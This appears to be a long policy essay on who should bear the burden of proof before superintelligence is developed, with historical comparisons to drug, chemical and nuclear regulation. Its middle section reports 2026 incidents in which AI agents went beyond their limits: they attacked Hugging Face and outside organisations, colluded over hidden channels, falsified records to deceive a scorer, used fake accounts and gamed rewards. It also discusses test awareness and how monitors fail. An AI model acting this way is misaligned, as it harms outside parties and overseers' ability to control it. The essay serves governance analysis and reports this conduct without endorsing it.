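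According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI is rewriting its safety framework because its models are approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023. The company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman went further and proposed limits on superintelligence that would require developers to demonstrate that their safeguards were sufficient before each increase. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

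In principle, this puts the burden of proof on developers for every step towards superintelligence. But Constantin points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a limit that rises with the evidence is still a limit if somebody independent can refuse to raise it. The proposal would need to name that person or body.

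### Producing evidence before verifying it

Cotra thinks it is too early to discuss how to verify safety cases, because companies' claims are still too imprecise to check. No company's public claims adequately cover all the important questions about loss of control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. She also doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk even for the next few months, because self-improvement might suddenly produce far more powerful systems.

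She would like outside investigators to act more like scientists than auditors, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for several ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible so readers can reach their own conclusions. Her example is METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. METR did not publish its prompts or code, but she thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can.

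Cotra expects this openness to help in several ways. Competitors could copy one another's safety methods and find out whether they work elsewhere, which is socially and legally difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the industry could help write the standards, and they would gain much less than company employees from going faster. Readers could also judge the evaluators, so a company would benefit less from choosing a friendly one.

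Companies may resist, as Anthropic did over METR's October report, because such evidence also helps competitors. OpenAI has since invited outside groups to work on its premises. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which will assess the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest and publication, and its value as public evidence will depend on how much the groups can publish.

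If Cotra is right, a regulator would find it very hard to judge a safety case about loss of control today. That supports the argument that the burden of proof would amount to a ban, at least for now. It doesn't support accepting the companies' assurances instead, because a regulator cannot check those either. A good safety case may still be possible later, since her proposal is meant to produce the evidence it would need.

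### Before training begins

A developer may have to show that it can control a model before there is a model to test. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful model can do harm while a company uses it internally, and that somebody could steal it from storage. METR therefore wanted companies to test models earlier and to forecast their abilities better before training. The attack on Hugging Face during an evaluation supports METR's argument that a model can do harm before release.

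Before training, a safety case can contain only forecasts, results from earlier models and plans for safeguards. The developer can still make an inability argument if it has good reason to expect the new model to be too weak to do serious harm. The developer of a superintelligence could hardly argue this, because great ability is part of the definition. It would have to show that a system nobody has observed will behave well or that people will be able to stop it, so a strict burden of proof is closer to a ban before training than at any later stage.

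A regulator could make the burden easier to meet by approving training in small steps, with evidence from each step supporting the case for the next. Buhl and colleagues' example already works a little like this, since the developer needs a new safety case after a limited amount of additional training. But the method works only if abilities grow gradually enough for testers to notice a problem before it becomes dangerous, and if the tests can expose it.

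The LessWrong commenter was wrong that a demand for evidence would stop all AI development, because developers can often show that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe. The objection is much stronger for the most capable models, and for superintelligence it seems correct at present. That may not trouble supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence, who openly call for a prohibition, but they still have to decide what would be enough to lift it.

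### What "broad scientific consensus" could mean

The Statement's test is a broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably. A government could check for that consensus by surveying experts. Suppose 95 out of 100 put the chance of losing control at 1%, and the other five put it at 50%. That looks like a consensus, and the average estimate is about 3.5%. The system would pass if the highest acceptable risk were 10%, as in the earlier example. But if the limit were 1 in 100,000, all 100 experts would agree that the risk was at least a thousand times too high.

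Scientists can agree about the size of a risk without settling whether it is acceptable. A legislature would have to set the limit on acceptable risk before asking scientists whether a developer had met it. It would also have to decide whose opinion counted, because people who study computer security, machine learning and the management of dangerous technologies might judge the same evidence differently.

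A panel that examined one safety case in detail would probably be more useful than a survey, since many respondents would not have seen the evidence. The UN's panel of 40 experts is a possible model, though it would need access to the developer's data. If every member relied on a single report by the company, their agreement would add little to that report. The openness that Cotra recommends would let other scientists repeat the work and find mistakes.

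The panel would also need a rule for disagreement. If it had to be unanimous, one member could block a system indefinitely. If a bare majority were enough, a government might allow superintelligence while nearly half the panel expected a disaster, which could hardly count as a *broad* consensus. A two-thirds or three-quarters majority would avoid both results, and the panel could be required to answer the minority's objections in writing. The majority required would largely determine how strong the evidence of control had to be. Under the Statement, the prohibition would remain if the panel could not reach that majority.

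Scientists might agree about one system without agreeing about superintelligence in general. If they accepted a safety case from one careful company, a government would have good reason to approve that company's system, but not a competitor's system built by other methods. The Statement's wording seems to require the broader agreement, which would have to cover every permitted developer's methods. Scientists also change their minds when new evidence appears, and by then a regulator might be unable to withdraw a superintelligence it had approved.

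## What the AI failures and tests of 2026 show

A panel judging whether people can control AI would have had far more evidence at the end of 2026 than at the start. Outside investigators had obtained more than a thousand records of what OpenAI's agents did and wrote around the time of the July attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic and the British government disclosed smaller incidents, and both then tested AI models for the same faults.

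### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, produced after six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit one specified flaw in a practice program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to the instructions, any other method would fail. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, and it ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack used a research model the company never intended to release.

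ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks have no solution because the practice program can't be broken into through the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

The agents found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared internal service. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the correct flags without breaking into anything. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, but the agents believed it would read their records and reject a flag obtained that way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The attack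 did nothing for their scores, and they could have passed days earlier with the flags they knew how to calculate.

METR found that agents recognised the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because it had no authority to attack an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

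By 12 July the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials. Early that morning most of the agents stopped running at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process ended them, but it doesn't know which. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's networks and gained full control of a research cluster before a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin halting the tests. The next day OpenAI linked the activity to the Hugging Face breach. In late May one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating.

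METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded several important questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and whether the company's fixes were adequate. METR also could not query the main model, because OpenAI had made it inaccessible. About 7% of the agents whose records METR examined had falsified part of those records. The falsifications it found were small trials, but it could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

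The records were so long that METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting choices, though it stands by its conclusions. A government that relied on such investigations would have the same difficulties with a larger incident, but it could compel a company to cooperate.

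### Smaller incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during hacking tests. It later found a fourth incident, from January. In all four, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment to get online.

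In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. An unreleased research model stopped when it identified its target as real. This may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the same run.

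Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it later changed its mind. When its researchers edited Mythos 5's record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to reasoning biased towards continuing the task and to a reckless willingness to do harm in completing it. The company's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

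The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident with Mythos 5, though the institute had deliberately turned on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

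The institute's researchers then recreated the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though Mythos 5 was the most extreme. The researchers therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even if the model has written that nothing around it is real.

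It is hard to say how common such incidents are. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious as its four, but only 9.2 million of those records showed any sign of internet access, and most of the models presumably had no reason to attack anyone. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions.

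### Less misbehaviour and more suspicion

Newer Claude models do much better in tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a test environment meant to keep them away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also simulated a hacking task that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets.

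Alongside these results, the table includes a measure of test awareness from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The measure is the share of Anthropic's automated audits in which researchers' tools for reading a model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made.

| Claude model | Went outside the weakened sandbox | Took severely harmful action in the simulated hacking task | Awareness of a test affected a choice |
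|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | about 80% | no figure |
| Opus 5 | no figure | about 30% | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | no figure | about 30% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | no figure | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | no figure | 43% |

UK AISI's figure for awareness is much higher. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of test cases. The two figures measure different things, since a model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it.

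XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Awareness could distort the results in either direction, since a model might behave well because it expects to be watched, or badly because it thinks nobody will be hurt. In Anthropic's simulated hacking task, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate what they would do on the real internet. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

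Suppose, as an invented example, that a model suspects it is being tested in 96 of 100 scenarios and misbehaves in three. If suspicion doesn't affect its behavior, it will misbehave about 3% of the time when it suspects nothing. But if it misbehaves only when it suspects nothing, all three failures came from the other four scenarios, a rate of 75%. Researchers could tell which is true by comparing its behavior in scenarios where it does and doesn't suspect a test, but they would need about 7,500 scenarios to get 300 in which it suspected nothing.

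The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before release is necessary but cannot be the main means of control. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and reauthorising them repeatedly. Its argument concerns an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which in about 29% of transcripts privately considered that it might be in a test.

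Monitoring has problems too. OpenAI says that its current monitors, AI systems that read an agent's written reasoning, would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but they were not running on those tests. The company has since improved them with the incident in mind, so this result is weaker evidence of how well they would catch something unfamiliar. Anthropic found that its monitors for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. A different monitor, which reviews the reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated.

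### Does good behaviour carry over?

In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that some alignment training affects behaviour in situations very different from those in the training. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the models' scores on that test but not their results in separate audits.

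In December, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a less encouraging account. In its *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May experiments, which also included training that did not carry over. Lindsey's statement is a better guide than the experiments to what Anthropic's training usually achieves, though the experiments are better evidence of what well-chosen training can do.

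Bad behaviour learned in training can also carry over to other settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed it to earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Anthropic's public models did nothing as bad in the hacking simulations. The company suspects that similar flaws in its ordinary training contributed to the July incidents. When it reviewed its training tasks in the spring, it found problems with more than 10% of the sets, including some that rewarded cheating and some that were broken. OpenAI likewise believes its agents' unauthorised messages resulted from training that taught agents to work together.

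These findings affect how much one can infer from Mythos 5.2's 3.1%. OpenAI is now training its models against the particular faults behind the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic has added tests for the faults in its own incidents. Scores on tests like these could improve while behaviour elsewhere stays much the same. Anthropic has some evidence against that worry, having found that more alignment training also reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training.

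### Has the burden shifted?

OpenAI, the developer, provides some of the strongest support for Miotti's view that governments have already had their warning. It calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that, without proper safeguards, agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The argument is that people who wanted danger demonstrated before any restriction now have that evidence, so developers should have to show that they can control what they build next. Amodei drew a more limited conclusion and asked for limits on pace.

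Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI had told them to hack something, given many of them impossible tasks and left out its usual safeguards. In a later test, the company found that its normal instructions and software for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise its surroundings. The agents also seem to have had no goal except passing. METR found that even when they falsified records, their stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people. The incidents show that agents can do serious unauthorised harm in pursuit of an assigned task, which is enough for a failure of control, but not that agents try to escape human control as an end in itself.

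The opposite reading is that people noticed the failures, contained them and made them rarer, as they would with any technology under control. Barnett and colleagues had expected roughly this pattern, and the companies' repairs, such as stronger isolation and live monitoring, are the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor recommended. For example, in one of UK AISI's own tests, a model tried to reach the institute's systems from an outside service after a mistake made the task impossible. UK AISI reports that the attempt triggered an alert, did no damage and leaked no information.

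The larger incidents fit this reading less well. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's agents. Anthropic started looking for incidents only after OpenAI's announcement and did not find the one from January until August. The attack on Hugging Face did limited damage, but the company had to shut out the last agents, and nobody has explained why most of the others stopped. The claim that failures have become rarer has the best support, subject to the doubts about test awareness. However, Anthropic, which supplied most of that evidence, does not treat it as a reason to let development proceed freely, and says that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities advance.

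The law firm Lowenstein Sandler took a position between these two in its advice to businesses on the first disclosures. It wrote that two announcements in nine days did not establish an industry-wide pattern, but that the risk was no longer hypothetical. Järviniemi and colleagues got similar results from other developers' models, which makes a pattern more likely.

The evidence is strong enough to support some restrictions even if their advocates bear the burden of proof. Broughel demands evidence of a serious or systemic problem and a supported theory of its cause. The incidents in hacking tests on current agents, together with the companies' own investigations, come close to meeting that standard. They would justify requiring companies to isolate these tests, monitor them live and report incidents. A ban on superintelligence needs a further argument about systems that do not exist, and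 so does the claim that developers could control a superintelligence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how hard that further argument is for a developer to make. It concludes that the expected harm from known misalignment in the company's models is low, and that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout without the company knowing. But it also lists ways these conclusions could be wrong. Models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. Such a change would weaken any inference from today's models to the next ones, whether reassuring or alarming.

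Future control may depend on people being able to monitor AI models, and the evidence about that is more direct. METR could reconstruct the July attack because the agents wrote out their reasoning, did little to disguise it and, as far as METR could tell, had not managed to erase their records. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. If that continues, investigators may learn less from a later incident, even if the agents are more dangerous.

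## How other fields have assigned the burden

Governments had to assign the burden of proof for drugs, chemicals and nuclear reactors long before the question arose for AI. Supporters of AI licensing often cite the drug laws as a success, while opponents cite the medicines those laws delayed.

### Drugs

In 1937 an American company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. The S.E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for throat infections, and shipped 633 crates after testing it only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an approval system for AI similar to the one for medicines.

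Congress had favoured a law on drug safety for some time, and the deaths prompted it to act. From 1938 companies had the burden of production: they had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. But the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *1962 Drug Amendments* explains that an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened, so if the agency was still undecided by then, the drug went on sale. The rule was far from a ban, as the agency received more than 6,000 applications in the first nine years, according to the FDA's history, *Part III*.

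The next change followed the discovery that thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept the drug off the American market, so most of the victims were abroad, though it still affected 17 births in the United States. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, so a company could no longer sell a drug until the agency approved it, and unresolved doubts counted against the company. Companies also had to prove that their drugs worked, using what the FDA describes as adequate and well-controlled clinical studies, and to submit a plan before testing a drug on people.

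Far fewer new drugs reached the market after the 1962 law. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, counts 233 new chemical entities (drugs never marketed before) in 1957–61, 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's effect in 1973. He modelled how the supply of new drugs responded to demand from 1948 to 1962, then projected the model forward. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year, but the actual average was 16, according to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, from a website critical of the FDA. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law. He also found that fewer than a tenth of new drugs had been ineffective even before the law, so the missing drugs were not mainly useless ones.

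The FDA first replied that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed. Grabowski and colleagues doubt this, because most academic lists of important drugs show a decline, and new drugs' share of sales fell from 20% to 5.5%. Later the agency argued that researchers had already made the easier discoveries, and pointed to similar declines in England, France and Germany. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, and that this caution would have reduced the number of new drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Advances in the study of poisons and birth defects were also making tests more expensive, whatever the law required.

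Peltzman's method attributed to regulation everything his model did not predict, so it could not separate the law's effect from that of these other causes. Grabowski and colleagues conclude that his figure probably includes losses from some of them. An estimate of 25 lost drugs a year is therefore probably too high, but none of the replies shows that the true loss was small.

Critics still argue that the law did more harm than thalidomide. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who say the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the birth defects. They are right that requiring proof of effectiveness would not have helped, since thalidomide was an effective sedative. The law's new controls on human testing were more relevant, because American doctors had been giving patients the drug in trials. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated approval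 of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, which suggests that a regulator can keep the burden of proof on companies and still reduce the harm from delay.

### Chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden of proof on the regulator. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict a chemical only if it had a reasonable basis to conclude that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk", and it had to use the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately.

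The EPA began work on asbestos in 1979. It reviewed more than 100 studies, concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure, and banned nearly all products containing it in 1989. It expected the ban to cost $450–800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

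The court agreed that asbestos was toxic. The EPA lost mainly because it had compared a ban only with no further regulation and had not calculated how many lives it could save with labels or stricter workplace rules. The court held that a regulator seeking the harshest measure bears the heaviest burden and must show that each milder one would not be enough. It also criticised the agency for ignoring the dangers of substitutes, some of which cause cancer, and for banning asbestos pipe at a cost of $43–76 million for each life saved. The ban survived for products that companies had already stopped making, according to a later clarification in Environmental Law Reporter (1992).

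The court was right to ask about alternatives. In the earlier example, the option of cheaper safeguards raised the threshold for a ban from 10% to 16%. But the EPA had spent ten years on one of the best-studied poisons in industry and still failed, which shows how hard a burden of proof can be to meet even after everyone accepts the danger. According to Rothschild (2024), the agency then stopped trying to use this power, the law was long considered a dead letter, and companies had never tested the vast majority of chemicals for safety.

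Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. It also required the EPA to make a finding about each new chemical before a company could sell it, a change similar to the one Congress had made for drugs in 1962. The EPA issued *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos* (2024), a new rule against the most common form of asbestos, 45 years after it had started work on the original ban.

The European Union had already taken another approach. Under a law that took effect in 2007, companies that make or import at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it and submit safety data. This rule, known by the slogan "no data, no market", mainly imposes a burden of production rather than a burden of proof. Once a company has registered a chemical, authorities that want to restrict it must usually show that the risk is unacceptable. Companies bear the burden of proof for a shorter list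 of especially hazardous substances, which they may use only with specific authorisation.

### Nuclear reactors

When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, it required licences for commercial reactors, three years before the first full-scale American plant started up. The applicant must supply the evidence, and the regulator may license a plant only if it finds "reasonable assurance" that the plant can operate without endangering the public. Many countries require applicants to show this in a safety case, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes something similar before companies train the most powerful AI models.

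"Reasonable assurance" did not specify how safe a reactor had to be. In 1986, seven years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set numerical goals. One is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people near a plant already face. The commission later adopted a simpler benchmark: serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can design reactors to meet these goals, though they are not strict conditions for a licence.

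No company could run a reactor for 10,000 years to test whether it meets the benchmark, so engineers list the ways cooling might fail and combine the failure rates of the parts. Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once in 100 years, and each of two backup pumps fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the core overheats about once in a million years. But if a single fault, such as a flood, disables both pumps one time in 1,000, the core overheats about once in 90,000 years. If the engineers leave a shared fault off their list, the calculation understates the risk. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the backup generators at Fukushima in Japan, and three cores melted.

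### Fishing and dumping at sea

By 1989 more than 1,000 ships were fishing the high seas with driftnets, some of them 48 kilometres long. The nets also entangled seabirds and marine mammals. *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 44/225* (1989) recommended a moratorium by June 1992. A region could avoid the moratorium, or have it lifted, only if the countries concerned took effective conservation measures based on joint "statistically sound analysis", so evidence from the fishing countries alone would not have been enough. A stricter United Nations draft would have imposed a moratorium until countries agreed that the unacceptable impact could be prevented.

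Two years later the evidence was still in dispute. The UN General Assembly (1991) noted that some members had reviewed the best available data and "failed to conclude that this practice has no adverse impact". It called on countries to halve driftnet fishing by mid-1992 and stop it on the high seas by the end of that year, while admitting that this would harm fishing communities. This is a very clear case of doubt counting against an activity. But the General Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, so countries still had to enforce the moratorium through their own laws.

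The rules on dumping waste at sea changed in a similar direction. The London Convention of 1972 listed materials that nobody could dump and let countries issue permits for the rest, so a harmful waste missing from the list could still be dumped with a permit. According to the *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes*, from the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, the 1996 London Protocol reversed this approach by banning all dumping except for certain categories, now eight, such as dredged material and fish waste. Even these need a permit. The *London Dumping Protocol* (1996) also allows exceptions in emergencies, for example to save lives.

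A list of permitted items can grow as evidence arrives. In 2006 the parties added carbon dioxide captured from industry, so that countries could store it under the seabed. But a strict treaty may attract fewer members. The protocol had 54 parties in July 2024, according to the Centre for International Law, while the IMO lists 87 for the older convention.

### Beef hormones

Trade law puts more of the burden on the government that restricts trade. The European Communities, a forerunner of the EU, banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the two complainants had to first present enough evidence to win if the Europeans did not rebut it. But the treaty on food safety requires such a ban to be based on a risk assessment, and the Appellate Body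 found that this one was not.

The standard was not especially high. A government may choose a very cautious level of protection and rely on a respected minority of scientists, and it does not have to show that the risk exceeds any particular size. But it cannot rely on the theoretical doubt that remains because science never proves anything perfectly safe. The Europeans had studies showing that hormones in general could cause cancer, but these did not examine the residues in meat from treated cattle. One scientist estimated that such meat might give cancer to one woman in a million, but he had not studied the residues either.

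For one hormone, MGA, there was almost no evidence. The United States and Canada declined to submit assessments because the material they knew of was commercially confidential, and the Europeans lost on that hormone too. A government with the burden of proof can therefore lose because it cannot see the existing evidence, as could easily happen with AI companies' internal tests. The treaty permits provisional restrictions when the science is insufficient, as long as the government keeps looking for more evidence, but the Europeans had chosen not to rely on that clause.

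The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated meat anyway. The United States and Canada responded with trade sanctions worth US$116.8 million and C$11.3 million a year, according to ASIL's *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again*. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017) reported that the EU still refused such meat more than 17 years after the sanctions began.

### What usually moved the burden

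| Case | Who had to show what | What led to the rule | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938 | Companies submitted evidence of safety, and the FDA had 60 days to object | More than 100 deaths | Each new drug |
| US drugs, 1962 | Companies had to show safety and effectiveness | Birth defects, mostly abroad | Each new drug |
| US chemicals, 1976–2016 | The EPA had to show unreasonable risk and use the least burdensome remedy | Pollution from chemicals already in use | Each chemical |
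| EU chemicals, since 2007 | Companies supply safety data | Decades of use with little testing | Each chemical above a tonne a year |
| US reactors, since 1954 | Applicants show that a plant is adequately safe | Known dangers of radiation | Each plant |
| Driftnets, 1989–91 | Fishing countries had to help show that regulation could prevent the harm | Wildlife dying in nets | A whole fishing method |
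| Ocean dumping, 1996 | Whoever wants to dump waste needs a permit for a listed category | Pollution under weaker rules | All dumping |
| Beef hormones, 1998 | The restricting government needed a risk assessment | A trade agreement | Each restriction |

The burden of proof usually moved towards the developer or user after people had seen serious harm. Reactors are the main exception, and even their numerical goals came after an accident. Congress had wanted a drug law before 1937 but did not pass one until people died, so better evidence alone may not persuade a legislature to act. By that standard, the attack on Hugging Face, which killed nobody, may have been too mild to change much. This history doesn't show that governments were right to wait. An earlier drug law would presumably have saved most of Massengill's victims, since a simple toxicity test would have revealed the poison.

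Most of these rules also apply to one product at a time. Governments did restrict driftnet fishing and dumping as whole activities, but people were already doing both, and there were other ways to catch fish and dispose of most waste. Neither is a close precedent for prohibiting a technology that nobody has built. A closer precedent is an amendment that the London Protocol's parties adopted in 2013 to control ocean fertilisation (adding nutrients to the sea so that plankton absorb more carbon dioxide). Few people had tried it, and mostly in small experiments. But the amendment takes effect only once enough countries accept it, and it provides for permits for genuine research, so it is not a complete prohibition.

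### How far AI resembles these cases

Researchers can test a drug on animals and then on a few volunteers before anyone has to decide whether to approve it. If the drug is dangerous, the harm is mostly limited to the people who take it. FDA inspectors also recovered the 234 gallons of Massengill's medicine that remained. By contrast, an AI agent may do harm while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's did, and millions of people may start using a new model on the same day. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can collect all the copies.

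For this reason *Certified Safe* proposes an approval process, modeled on aircraft certification, that would start before training. A company would forecast the new model's abilities, describe its security and obtain permission to train it. During training, the regulator would list the requirements the model must meet, and the company would plan an experiment to test each one. After training, the company would run the experiments and could release the model only if it passed. The regulator would decide which models to cover by the computing power used to train them, because their abilities are hard to know in advance. Belfield supports a similar measure for the same reason.

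*Certified Safe* acknowledges serious difficulties, including that a company might use a model internally without permission. The regulator would also need a complete list of requirements and reliable experiments to test each one, but it has neither for loss of control. Doctors can count how many patients recover or die in each arm of a drug trial, but no comparable measurement shows that people will keep control of a more capable AI system. An AI system, unlike a drug, might also behave differently because it is being tested.

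The lack of an agreed test for controllability looks a little less decisive in light of the history of drug law. Congress put the burden of production on companies in 1938 but did not require well-controlled studies until 1962. The demand for evidence therefore came first, and it probably encouraged better methods. But in 1938 the FDA already had crude tests that could detect a poison like Massengill's elixir. A regulator of superintelligence might have no test that could detect the failure it most feared, and would then have to approve systems blindly or approve none.

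Reactors are a better comparison in one respect, since the worst accident is rare, affects many people and has to be prevented without trial and error. But engineers can calculate the chance of a reactor accident because they understand the physics and have records of how often pumps fail. Nobody has such records for an AI system's safeguards. A capable AI system, unlike a pump, might also try to get past its safeguards. If it found one method that defeated all of them, multiplying their separate failure rates would greatly underestimate the chance that they all fail.

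The driftnet and dumping rules show that governments can agree to let doubt count against an activity. They could agree partly because the activities were easy to define. A driftnet has a measurable length, and fish waste is the same material wherever a ship dumps it. The same AI model may write poetry, design drugs and break into computers, so a list of permitted uses would reveal little about what it could do. A limit on computing power would be easier to define and perhaps to inspect. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips are each done by only one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the limit would miss a dangerous system that needed less computing power than expected. Stopping a thousand fishing boats also cost the world much less than halting advanced AI would.

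Some critics conclude that the product-approval model does not suit general-purpose AI. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American think tank AEI, argues that regulators should write rules for particular applications instead of applying one general framework. Such rules would work fairly well for an AI system that reads X-rays, because a hospital can compare its answers with later diagnoses. They would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not yet put them to any use.

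## Who must show what under current AI laws and proposals

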